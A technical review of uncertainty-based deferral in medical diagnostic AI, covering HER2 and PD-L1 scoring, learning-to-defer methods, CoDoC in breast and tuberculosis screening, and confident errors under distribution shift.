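*Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to work out most of what deferral achieved. The team, at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a cheap scanner without lenses. A sensor records the pattern that laser light makes after passing through stained tissue, and a set of neural networks scores HER2 directly from that pattern. The hardware probably causes few of the errors, because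 the same kind of software reached at most 83.7% accuracy when trained on images from a commercial slide scanner, compared with 80.8% for the new device.

The test set contained 412 tissue cores (discs about 1 mm across) from 245 patients. Five networks score each core. The software normally uses the most confident answer, but a 2+ or 3+ from any network takes priority if its confidence is at least the average of the five networks' top confidences. Shen and colleagues chose this rule because they regard a missed HER2-positive tumour as worse than a false alarm. With this rule, the five networks recognised 68% of 2+ cores, compared with 57% for a single network.

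The ensemble here improves the score itself. The uncertainty estimate comes from Monte Carlo dropout, with 256 runs per core and a dropout rate of 70%:

figure of merit = confidence without dropout ÷ standard deviation of the confidence across the runs

A high figure of merit means a confident and steady answer. The software releases a score only if its figure of merit exceeds a threshold, which is 12.1 for a score of 0, 16.2 for 1+, 11.6 for 2+ and 21.2 for 3+. Suppose a core gets 1+ with a confidence of 0.90. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the figure of merit is 18 and the software releases the score. If the standard deviation is 0.06, the figure of merit is 15 and the core goes to a pathologist. A core scored 3+ with a figure of merit of 18 would also go to a pathologist, because the threshold for 3+ is 21.2.

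The researchers set these thresholds on separate validation data, aiming to catch more than 30% of the errors. On the test set, the rule withheld 30.4% of the wrong scores and 7.2% of the correct ones. In whole cores:

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 309 | 55 | 364 |
| Deferred | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Total | 333 | 79 | 412 |

This rule deferred 48 cores and caught 24 errors, whereas deferring 48 at random would have caught about nine. But it missed 55 of the 79 errors, and the software had already scored half of the deferred cores correctly.

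### Why 84.9% is not the accuracy of the whole arrangement

Shen and colleagues report that deferral raised accuracy from 80.8% to 84.9%, or 309 correct scores out of 364 released. The increase came from excluding the 48 deferred cores, on which the software did badly, and no individual core's score improved.

Shen and colleagues did not have pathologists score those cores as part of such an arrangement, so any figure for all 412 cores requires an assumption.

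| Assumed accuracy of experts on the 48 deferred cores | Accuracy over all 412 cores |
|---|---|
| 50% (the same as the software) | 80.8% |
| 68.9% (stand-in) | about 83% |
| 85% | 84.9% |
| 100% | 86.7% |

The 68.9% is the rate at which the study's three pathologists agreed on 2+ cores. It is only a stand-in for pathologists' accuracy on the deferred cores, since agreement is not the same as accuracy and not all the deferred cores were 2+. It still seems more realistic than assuming perfect accuracy, because the same three pathologists all agreed on only 75.9% of cores overall.

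On this assumption, deferral removes about nine of the 79 errors and requires 48 expert readings. Even perfect experts could not raise the overall accuracy above 86.7%, because they would not see the 55 wrong scores that the software released. The published 84.9% would be the combined accuracy of the software and the experts only if the experts were right on about 85% of the deferred cores.

Shen and colleagues also tried looser thresholds, which withheld 16 of the wrong scores (20.2%) and 12 of the correct ones (3.6%). The stricter thresholds send 20 more cores to experts, and the software had scored 12 of those correctly. Experts who were right 68.9% of the time would score about 14 correctly, so the laboratory would gain roughly two correct scores from 20 extra readings.

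Two features of the test set make these results hard to apply in a working laboratory. The researchers selected equal numbers of each score, although this probably made little difference to the overall accuracy, which is about 80% when weighted by the mix of scores in the training data. More seriously, they left out cores without a reliable reference score, including some that stained poorly and that pathologists disagreed about substantially. That was reasonable for measuring accuracy, since nobody could say which answers were right. But a laboratory cannot leave these cores out, and they are the ones it is most important for a deferral rule to catch.

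### When pathologists score the deferred slides

The PD-L1 study comes closer to measuring how well the software and a pathologist score together, because three pathologists had scored every slide. Xu and colleagues simulated deferral by keeping the software's scores for the slides with the lowest uncertainty and using one pathologist's recorded scores for the rest. They compared the combined scores with the average of the other two pathologists' scores, and repeated this with each pathologist in turn.

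| Coverage | Software's average error on released slides | Average error over all slides |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.70 points | 6.96 points |
| 90% | 5.48 | 6.69 |
| 85% | 4.96 | 6.49 |
| 80% | 4.92 | 6.95 |
| 70% | 2.45 | 6.37 |
| 0% (pathologist alone) | – | 6.01 |

(The middle column uses the average of all three pathologists as the reference standard, so the two columns are not exactly comparable.)

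At 70% coverage, the error on released slides was less than half what it was with no deferral, but the error over all slides fell by less than a tenth. A reader who looked only at the middle column would greatly overestimate the benefit.

At 85% coverage, the software deferred 17 of the 114 slides. Judging from the published averages, the software was off by about 17 points on those slides, and a single pathologist by about 14. Sending them to a pathologist helped only a little because the pathologists also found them difficult. Across the whole set, the software's uncertainty correlated almost as strongly with the pathologists' disagreement as with its own error (rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.77).

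*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) also found that unaided pathologists agreed much less with each other on cases where the model had low confidence. Good uncertainty estimates may therefore tend to select the cases where experts can help least.

In the simulation, the combined error with deferral was slightly higher than that of a pathologist alone at every level of coverage studied, although at the two levels for which Xu and colleagues give a margin of error, the difference could be due to chance. The case for deferral here is that it saves labour. One pathologist could read 15–30% of the slides, instead of all of them, with little loss of accuracy, which could help a short-staffed laboratory. Xu and colleagues propose a more cautious workflow, in which a pathologist remains responsible for the final report on every slide.

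### Whether the rule withholds the harmful errors

An error of 15 percentage points on a PD-L1 slide is harmless if the true value is 80%, since 65% leads to the same treatment options, but an error of one point can matter if the true value is 0.5%, because it can move the score across the 1% cut-off. The standard deviation across the 15 networks doesn't reflect this difference. If their answers for a slide range from 0.6% to 1.6%, the standard deviation is small and the software releases the score, although the answers fall on both sides of the cut-off. If the answers range from 65% to 95%, the software sends the slide to a pathologist, although they are all in the top category.

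Before deferral, the software put 30 of the 114 slides in the wrong category: 24 on the wrong side of the 1% cut-off and 6 on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off. Deferring the 17 most uncertain slides caught 4 of the 6 errors at the 50% cut-off but none of the 24 at the 1% cut-off. Deferring 17 slides at random would have caught between four and five category errors, so the uncertainty estimate did no better than chance at finding them, even though it tracked the size of the scoring errors very well.

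Xu and colleagues added warning flags for scores near the cut-offs, but in their main analysis they didn't use the flags to decide which slides to defer. When they deferred flagged slides first, the 17 deferred slides contained about seven category errors instead of four. The improvement could be smaller on new slides because the researchers had designed the flags on these same slides.

HER2 scores are already categories, so a spread in percentage points cannot mislead in the same way. A deferral rule can still catch the less important errors and miss the more important ones. Shen and colleagues also report accuracy on the simpler question of whether a core is 0/1+ or 2+/3+. It was 92.5% for all cores and 94.8% for those with released scores. So about 31 cores were on the wrong side of the line between 1+ and 2+ before deferral, and about 19 of those errors remained among the released scores.

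| Type of error | Before deferral | Withheld | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the line between 1+ and 2+ | 31 | 12 (39%) | 19 |
| Between 0 and 1+, or between 2+ and 3+ | 48 | 12 (25%) | 36 |

The rule seems to have been somewhat better at catching errors across the middle line, though with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. It also withheld every 3+ core that the software scored as 0 and every 1+ core that the software scored as 3+. These are among the worst possible mistakes, but there cannot have been many of the first kind, because the percentages Shen and colleagues give for each score imply that the software misread only seven 3+ cores in total, compared with 27 at 1+ and 33 at 2+.

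A 2+ tumour scored as 1+ gets no gene test, so this error can leave a HER2-positive tumour undetected. In the test data for *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring*, 106 of 161 tumours scored 2+ proved HER2-positive after that test, though the share will differ between laboratories. The 19 released errors across the line between 1+ and 2+, in either direction, are therefore a serious problem for any plan to release scores without review.

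Shen and colleagues' argument that a false alarm mainly leads to a confirmatory test holds for a wrong 2+ but not for a wrong 3+, which counts as HER2-positive without further testing under the 2023 guideline summarised in *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*. A 2+ core scored as 3+ is still counted as correct in the 94.8% figure, because 2+ and 3+ fall in the same one of the two groups.

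### How newer drugs change the count

Grouping 0 with 1+ also hides errors at the boundary between them, which has become important because of trastuzumab deruxtecan. *HER2‐Ultralow*, whose authors include employees of the drug's makers, reports that the drug has US approval for metastatic breast cancers that are HER2-low (1+, or 2+ without extra gene copies) and is now approved for ultralow tumours too.

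The evidence for the ultralow group comes from DESTINY-Breast06, a trial in patients whose metastatic tumours also had hormone receptors. The median time before the cancer progressed was 13.2 months with the drug in both the low and ultralow groups. With chemotherapy it was 8.1 months in the low group and 8.3 in the ultralow group.

Some of the 48 errors that look harmless in the two-group result can therefore affect treatment. At least eight of them must be confusions between 0 and 1+, because the software misread only 40 cores with a true score of 2+ or 3+. The actual number could be much higher. A patient whose 1+ tumour is scored 0 may remain eligible for the drug if the report still notes faint staining, but may lose eligibility if it gives only the score.

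The software in this study gives the same score, 0, to ultralow tumours and to tumours with no staining. A core can therefore get the correct score, with high confidence, while the treatment decision is still open. Lower uncertainty about the software's four scores would not help, because none of them separates these two groups.

Adding a fifth category would be difficult because the reference standard is weak at this end of the scale. In *HER2‐Ultralow*, at least one of the first two pathologists classified 171 of the 300 slides as ultralow, but both did so for only 54. If software trained on one pathologist's scores disagreed with the other pathologist, it would be hard to tell which was wrong, and so whether a deferral rule had caught an error.

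### Sending the case for another test

When software and pathologists struggle with the same slides, testing the tissue may be better than sending the image to another reader. HER2 scoring already works this way, since a 2+ is in effect a decision to defer to the gene test. *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring* reports that pathologists may prefer 2+ in borderline cases to make sure that a test follows. Its software was adjusted to match, so that it gives a 2+ when 5% of the tumour area has that level of staining, instead of 10%.

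A laboratory could treat uncertainty between 1+ and 2+ in the same way and order the gene test directly. The test would settle whether the tumour has extra gene copies, which two pathologists cannot determine by discussing the strength of a stain. The laboratory would also run more tests, and many would be negative.

*A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) describes a model that predicts HER2 status from the routine H&E slide that every case already has, without the HER2 stain. The model can rank 2+ tumours so that the ones most likely to have extra gene copies are tested first. It can also flag a case when its confident prediction disagrees with the score from the HER2 stain. Because this signal comes from a different slide, it could expose a confident but wrong score that a threshold on the scoring software's own uncertainty would miss. However, the model does not measure the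 HER2 protein directly, so it does not replace the HER2 stain or the gene-copy test.

Prostate pathology offers an older example. When a pathologist cannot tell from the ordinary slide whether a few glands are cancerous, an extra stain can show whether the glands have lost a layer of cells that benign glands usually keep. Chatrian, Colling and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies*, trained software to request this stain before the pathologist opens the case. The software learned directly from 219 slides for which pathologists had requested the stain and 80 for which they had not, rather than using the uncertainty of a diagnostic network.

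The stain often changes the diagnosis. Of 67 spots that looked suspicious but contained too few glands for a firm diagnosis, 20 proved to be cancer. Pathologists spent an average of 33.4 minutes on cases that needed the stain and 17.9 minutes on the others, partly because they had to return to the stained cases days later. Chatrian and colleagues estimated that requesting the stain automatically would save about 11 minutes per case. The software reached 99% accuracy in its first tests but agreed with pathologists only 81% of the time on a separate set of 222 images.

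That would be a poor result for software that released diagnoses, but it is more tolerable here because a pathologist still reads every case. An unnecessary request wastes a stain, and if the software misses a needed one, the pathologist orders it later, as happens now.

Neither the gene test nor the model for ordinary slides can determine whether a tumour scores 0 or 1+. The gene test counts gene copies and does not measure faint protein staining, and the model cannot identify HER2-low tumours. A laboratory unsure about one of these slides can ask another pathologist to look at it or repeat the HER2 stain, but reading the new stain requires the same judgement.

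## Deciding which cases go to an expert

An uncertainty estimate ranks cases, but a laboratory still has to decide how uncertain a case must be before it goes to a pathologist. The oldest rule compares the expected harm from an error by the model with the cost of a human reading. Later rules also account for how likely the pathologist is to get the case wrong.

### Chow's rule

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the study of such rules to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Suppose an error costs 1 unit and a human reading costs *c*. If the software's score has a probability *p* of being right, releasing it costs 1 − *p* on average. Chow's rule is then:

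defer if 1 − *p* > *c*

The HER2 slide in the previous section got a score of 1+ with a confidence of 0.62. If that confidence is accurate, the score has a 0.38 probability of being wrong. A laboratory that thinks one error is as bad as five readings would set *c* at 0.2 and defer the slide, because 0.38 is greater than 0.2. This gives the same confidence threshold of 0.8 as before, so a laboratory that picks 0.8 is treating one error as equal to five readings, even if it never chose that ratio.

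The rule can also account for some errors being more harmful than others. The software gave the same slide a 3% chance of being a 0, a 33% chance of being a 2+ and a 2% chance of being a 3+. Suppose reporting 1+ does 1 unit of harm if the truth is 0, 5 units if it is 2+ (because the patient misses the gene test) and 20 units if it is 3+. The expected harm of releasing the score is then 0.03 + 1.65 + 0.40, or about 2.1 units. Most of that comes from the possible 2+, which a plain confidence threshold treats like any other error.

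All this depends on *p* being accurate, but a neural network's confidence is often inaccurate. Mao also describes a later criticism by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who argued that a confidence threshold is generally not the best rule unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

### When the expert is no better

Chow's rule gives every human reading the same cost. A laboratory can raise *c* to cover the average pathologist's error rate, but a single number cannot show that pathologists find some slides much harder than others. If *e* is the expert's chance of misreading this particular case, deferring it costs *c* + *e*, and the comparison becomes:

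defer if 1 − *p* > *c* + *e*

Suppose the software has a 38% chance of misreading each of two slides, and a pathologist's reading costs 0.05 times as much as a misreading. The pathologist would misread the first slide 5% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Chow's rule defers both. Deferring the first lowers the expected cost from 0.38 to 0.10, but deferring the second raises it from 0.38 to 0.45, because the laboratory pays for a reading and the chance of error rises to 40%.

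Slides that are hard for both are probably common in pathology, as the PD-L1 study by Xu and colleagues suggested.

A laboratory may have a fixed amount of pathologist time instead of a price per reading. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that the best rule then ranks cases by the software's expected error minus the human's (the triage score with its sign reversed) and defers those above a threshold. The threshold never falls below zero, so even when pathologists have time left over, the rule does not send them slides on which the software is expected to do better.

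### Learning to defer

Nobody knows *e* for a new slide, so it has to be estimated. Learning to defer means training the deferral rule on data about both the software's errors and the experts' errors. The standard version comes from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Each training example consists of an image, the correct answer and an expert's answer.

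The network has one output for each possible score and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log(output for the correct score) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer")

Training always pushes up the output for the correct score. It also pushes up the "defer" output when the expert was right, but not when the expert was wrong, because the second term then disappears. The network can therefore learn from the image which cases the expert tends to get right.

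Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software. Suppose the software's best score for a slide has a 62% chance of being right and the expert has a 70% chance. The ideal outputs are 0.62/1.70 = 0.36 for the score and 0.70/1.70 = 0.41 for "defer", so the slide goes to the expert. If the expert's chance is only 55%, the outputs are 0.40 and 0.35, so the software scores the slide.

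Raghu and colleagues trained their software first and estimated the two error rates afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag objected that software trained this way cannot adapt to the expert. For example, a model may be too simple to do well on two different groups of patients. If the expert is excellent on the larger group, the model should concentrate on the smaller one, but a model trained alone compromises between them and may do badly on each. In 200 simulated trials of this situation, training the two parts together raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs of everyday objects, it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training. The two approaches did about equally well in a test on offensive tweets, where the network could fit the data well.

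Joint training has practical drawbacks. Software that has specialised in the cases an expert finds hard may do worse on all the others, so a hospital could not safely switch to full automation for a night when the expert is away. Joint training also requires access to the software's internals, which a hospital that buys an approved product doesn't have. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays, but with synthetic experts.

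Their tweet experiment also measured how much more often each arrangement wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the software alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the two shared the work under the separately trained rule, the gap was 0.45. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a combined system treats patient groups evenly just because the software or the expert does.

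### When the score is a number

The ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pumps out. Suppose treatment changes when the ejection fraction is below 40%, and software estimates it from an ultrasound scan, with a standard deviation for each estimate.

One patient's estimate is 42% ± 5% and another's is 60% ± 8%. The decision about the second patient is much more certain, even though the estimate is less precise. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 34% chance that the first patient is really below 40%, and a 0.6% chance that the second is.

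Chow's rule works here if the laboratory applies it to the decision. The table assigns invented losses of 10 units to missing a value below 40%, 2 to treating a patient unnecessarily, and 0.5 to an expert reading.

| Software's estimate | Chance that the true value is on the other side of 40% | Expected cost of releasing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 ± 5 | 34% | 3.4 | Defer |
| 60 ± 8 | 0.6% | 0.06 | Release |
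| 42 ± 1 | 2.3% | 0.23 | Release |
| 30 ± 8 | 11% | 0.21 | Release |

A rule that deferred every estimate with a standard deviation above 6 would send the wrong one of the first two patients to an expert. Deferral failed at the 1% cut-off in the PD-L1 study for the same reason. Whether to defer a case also depends on which decisions the estimate will inform. If another treatment decision had a cut-off at 50%, the patient at 60 ± 8 would have an 11% chance of being below it, and might need a review after all.

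Reviewing the patient at 42 ± 5 helps only if the expert measures more precisely than the software. If the true value is 39% and a cardiologist's readings also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the cardiologist will report a value above 40% about 42% of the time. Averaging four independent readings lowers this only to 34%. Each such error may do little harm, because a patient at 39% is much like a patient at 41%. But their frequency is a reason to consider a different test instead of another reading of the same scan.

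Learning to defer needed new mathematics for scores that are numbers rather than categories. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, point out that, unlike a 62% output for "1+", a predicted value of 42 contains no information about confidence. A network also can't have one output for every possible number plus one for "defer", so they use two functions, one that predicts the number and one that decides who should provide it. The second can be trained after the first, so the method can be used with existing scoring software that can't be modified.

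Okati and colleagues' method works with any measure of error that has an upper limit, so a developer could in principle count an error only when it crosses the cut-off, instead of counting percentage points. The developer would also have to use the experts' individual readings, because Okati and colleagues showed that averaging them gives the wrong answer. If half of all cardiologists would read a heart as 35% and half as 45%, and the truth is 40%, the average is exactly right, but whoever gets the case will be wrong by 5 points.

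### CoDoC: a deferral rule for locked software

CoDoC, the best-known medical deferral system, works without retraining the diagnostic system it is added to. Researchers at Google and DeepMind developed it with several partners. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes the method. CoDoC receives only the score that a finished diagnostic system gives an image, not the image itself, and uses that score to determine whether to accept the system's answer or defer to clinicians.

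To set the rule, a hospital needs three facts about each of a set of past cases: the software's score, what the clinicians decided, and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC divides the cases into four groups and estimates how the scores are distributed in each:

- patients with the disease whom the clinicians flagged
- patients with the disease whom the clinicians cleared
- patients without the disease whom the clinicians flagged
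- patients without the disease whom the clinicians cleared

CoDoC uses these four distributions to compute an advantage function, which compares the clinicians with the software at each score. The software clears everyone who scores below its own threshold. Deferring those cases catches the diseased patients whom clinicians would flag, but it also adds false positives when clinicians flag healthy people. The software flags everyone above the threshold, so deferring those cases avoids some false positives but misses the diseased patients whom clinicians would clear. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity.

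In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer. The software recalls a woman for further tests if her score is 0.5 or more. Sensitivity and specificity have equal weight.

| Software's score | Software's answer | Gain from deferring | Loss from deferring | Advantage of deferring | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | Clear | 1 more cancer found | 210 more false positives | 0.010 − 0.021 = −0.011 | Release |
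| 0.3–0.4 | Clear | 6 more cancers found | 60 more false positives | 0.060 − 0.006 = +0.054 | Defer |
| 0.5–0.6 | Recall | 340 fewer false positives | 2 more cancers missed | 0.034 − 0.020 = +0.014 | Defer |
| 0.9–1.0 | Recall | 35 fewer false positives | 6 more cancers missed | 0.004 − 0.060 = −0.056 | Release |

(The calculation divides cancers by 100 and false positives by 9,900.)

The advantage crosses zero between 0.1 and 0.3 and again between 0.6 and 0.9, and these two points are the edges of the deferral region. In this example, equal weights make one missed cancer as bad as 99 false positives, because there are 99 times as many women without cancer as with it.

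The crossings are hard to locate in real data because a hospital may have only a few dozen cancers to work with. Many pairs of edges then give exactly the same results on past cases. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing. It replaces each past case with a small hump centred on its score and adds up the humps, so that each distribution becomes a continuous curve and the advantage function has definite zero crossings. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing and a direct search for the best edges did almost equally well on large datasets, but smoothing did better on a small American one.

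### Results in UK breast screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. CoDoC either accepted the software's answer or deferred to the decision this process had reached at the time.

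The headline result is 25% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity, with 66% less work for clinicians. Both the preprint and the journal version give these figures in their summaries, but the detailed results in the preprint are slightly different:

| | Double reading | CoDoC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67.6% | 68.3% | About 3 more cancers found |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 96.9% | About 200 fewer false positives |
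| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 | 41 | −15% |
| Readings per mammogram | 2.1 | 0.7 | −67% |

The workload figures agree, but the false-positive figures do not quite match. A fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer is a 21% reduction, or 23% at most allowing for rounding. The same difference is about 26% of the lower rate, so the headline figure may have used CoDoC's rate as the base. The 15% figure is smaller because it covers all recalls, including those of women with cancer, which hardly changed in number. The safest summary is that false positives fell by about a fifth.

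The reduction in readings implies that the software's answer was final for about two-thirds of the mammograms. This saves a great deal of labour, with no sign of lost accuracy on this dataset.

In the preprint, Dvijotham and colleagues also make the bolder but less convincing claim that CoDoC, when deferring to a single reader, was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. In that version, specificity was 96.5% and sensitivity was 64.4%. Compared with double reading, it would have produced about 100 fewer false positives and missed about 13 more cancers, which many screening programmes would not consider an improvement. The statistical test for "no worse" allowed a difference of five percentage points, or about 21 of the 414 cancers.

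CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The software wrongly recalled women in this group more often than the readers did. CoDoC removed much of this excess but did no better than the readers alone.

### When no threshold could have helped

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, with a sputum test as the reference standard. With three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and used one radiologist reading for every three or four people. It did not significantly improve results with the two most accurate systems.

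To test whether a better rule would have worked, the researchers gave the method two unfair advantages: up to ten deferral regions instead of one, and regions chosen using the correct answers for the test cases. Even then, the result was very close to that of the software alone, so no rule based only on these systems' confidence scores could have helped significantly.

The radiologists were less accurate overall than all five systems, and they did better than the two best systems in hardly any range of scores. Two X-rays with the same score can be difficult for different reasons, so a rule that examined the image might still find cases in which the radiologists do better, and the experiment did not rule this out. A hospital can run this test on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system, and could avoid the expense if the result is negative.

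### Readings made before anyone deferred a case

The main reservation about CoDoC is that all the human readings were historical, which is also true of the retinal study by Raghu and colleagues. When the CoDoC simulation deferred a mammogram, it used the decision readers had made years earlier, without knowing that the case would be difficult for software.

If readers behave differently under deferral, both the results above and the best rule would change. CoDoC derives its zero crossings from clinicians' past decisions. If clinicians start to recall more of the deferred women, the two distributions for flagged patients go up, the other two go down, and the old zero crossings may be in the wrong place. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledged that only prospective studies with readers could measure the real gain.

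### Choosing among several experts

A hospital usually has more than one person who could read a deferred case. Mao and colleagues give each expert a cost, which is a base fee plus that expert's expected error, and choose the option with the lowest cost. Suppose the expected error on an ejection fraction is 6 points for the software, 5 for a junior doctor and 2 for a senior cardiologist. If the doctors' fees are equivalent to 2 and 3 points, the costs are 6 for the software, 7 for the junior doctor and 5 for the cardiologist, so the cardiologist gets the scan. If the cardiologist's fee rises to 5, the software scores the scan instead.

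Choosing an expert for each case requires an estimate of every expert's error on every kind of case, and the data for that are expensive. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) compares trained methods, which used 8,000 labelled skin images per expert, with its own method, which needed 840 and no training. This method first produces a conformal prediction set for each case. If the set has one label, the software's answer normally stands. Otherwise the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling the labels in the set apart.

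If the software could not decide between HER2 scores of 1+ and 2+, the method would send the slide to the pathologist with the best record on that distinction, even if a colleague were more accurate overall. On the skin images, the method was slightly more accurate than the best trained method with two of three networks and slightly less accurate with the third, but it deferred 32–39% of the images, compared with 7–15% for the trained method. It also assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases with the same label, and the nine skin experts were synthetic.

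Experts also have limited time, and some are unavailable. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, built a system for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, that first decides whether to defer an image and then chooses among the experts available for it. The system had 12 experts and a penalty for sending too much work to a few of them. The busiest expert received 25% of the deferred images, compared with 88% under one rival method.

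On 899 test images, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the software alone to 96.0% with 43.7% of the images deferred. False positives fell from about 211 to 21, but missed glaucoma cases rose from 9 to 15. The published costs imply that Zhan counted a missed case as only about a third worse than a false positive. The exchange looks good unless one missed case is as bad as about 32 false positives, and a screening programme should make that judgement for itself.

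### What newer work has added

Most research on learning to defer has used simulated experts. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. They describe this as a first for medical images, but CoDoC had already used real readings, so the claim can hold only for rules trained in the learning-to-defer tradition.

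The usual method, which assigns each case to either the software or the radiologist, had an accuracy of 92.0%, the same as the software alone. Adding a third option, in which the radiologist sees the software's answer, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of the decisions deferred. This suggests that a deferral system should also determine when to show the expert the software's answer.

The result is weaker evidence that the rule can recognise difficult images. A version given only which of 14 findings was in question, without the image or the software's output, also reached 97.5%. It could only have learned which findings to leave to the software and which to send to a guided radiologist. That may be useful to a hospital, and it is simple to check, but it doesn't pick out the unusual X-ray among ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into a single average reader,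 because different radiologists had read different images.

Other work has changed what the deferral rule can respond to. *DeferredSeg* (2026) defers single pixels, so an expert could correct part of an outline instead of redrawing all of it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can adjust as the expert's accuracy changes. These changes in accuracy were simulated. In pathology, confirmation of an answer may take weeks or never come, so such a rule would have little recent evidence of the expert's accuracy.

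None of these newer studies tested its rule prospectively, on patients as they arrived. Zhan used existing image collections, one of which had no expert decisions of its own, and states that the system still needs prospective validation and regulatory review before anyone uses it.

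## Errors that are not flagged

When the software makes an error with high confidence, a deferral rule releases it without review. Such errors can become more common when a hospital's patients or equipment differ from those the developer used, and this is the main threat to the fifth premise.

### What a confidence rule missed on brain scans

Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a simple rule on 1,000 MRI images that showed one of three kinds of brain tumour or no tumour. The classifier was a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. The rule withheld an answer if the most probable of the four possible answers had a probability below 60%, or if the probability was spread widely over several answers.

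The model was wrong on 34 images. The rule withheld 18 answers, of which 12 were wrong, and released the other 22 errors. Even if experts had then read all 18 images correctly, the error rate would have fallen only from 3.4% to 2.2%. A perfect rule that withheld 18 answers would still have left 16 errors, so the signal was fairly good. Catching more errors would have required withholding more answers, but how many more is unknown because Alshamlan did not keep the probabilities for individual images. Alshamlan also could not rule out that the thresholds had been chosen on the test images, which would make the result look better than it should.

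The model missed a tumour altogether in only one of the 34 errors. In the other 33, it confused one kind of tumour with another. Of the 34 errors, 23 were on meningiomas, which are usually benign. The model would therefore look excellent if it were used only to detect tumours, but less so if its answer decided the treatment.

These test images came from the same collection as the training images. Even without a new scanner or a new group of patients, nearly two-thirds of the errors were not flagged.

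### How software can be confidently wrong

A network's confidence reflects how far an image is from the decision boundaries learned in training. If a boundary is in the wrong place, the network can score an image incorrectly with high confidence, so the image is not flagged for expert review.

One cause is a misleading feature. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so tubes and fluid often appear together in training X-rays. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain that a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis. Their X-rays don't look unusual, so nothing in them makes the network uncertain. Patient characteristics could mislead a network in the same way. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world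 generalization* (2024) reports that networks trained to find disease in X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images also learn a good deal about patients' age, race and sex.

A network can also learn mistakes from the people who labelled its training images. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied a public set of skin photographs in which dermatologists had marked signs such as redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that a photograph was marked as showing redness were about one-sixth as high for dark skin as for light skin. A network trained on these labels reproduced most of that difference on new photographs, although it was not given the patients' skin tone.

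Li and colleagues checked whether the network's uncertainty could find the likely omissions. They took 643 photographs labelled as having no redness, 188 of which had a separate caption that mentioned it. When they compared a photograph that had such a caption with one that did not, the uncertainty was higher for the first only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Guessing from the name of the disease alone was right 72% of the time. The captions are an imperfect reference because the dermatologists who checked them saw the same photographs. The captions also did not confirm that omissions were more common on dark skin. But the failure of the uncertainty estimate makes sense, because a network that has learned to overlook faint redness will give the same wrong label.

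Errors on unfamiliar images can also go unflagged. A HER2 network's four outputs add up to 1 for any image, including a fold in the tissue or a kind of tumour that was absent from training, and none of the outputs means "none of these". An unfamiliar image may fall near a boundary between scores, which makes the network uncertain, but it may also fall far from every boundary and get a confident score. Repeated runs and ensembles help only if their answers differ on such an image, and they may all give the same wrong answer.

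### Higher accuracy with many missed abnormalities

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five networks to distinguish abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. When they divided the images at random for training and testing, accuracy was 97% and sensitivity was 95%. To imitate a change of equipment, they also trained the networks on 837 images of one pixel size and tested them on 5,909 images of other sizes. Accuracy fell to 68% and sensitivity to 42% or 46% (the paper gives both figures).

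Uncertainty also became less useful for detecting errors. With the random division, it was on average more than five times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, but on images of other sizes it was only 1.4 times as high.

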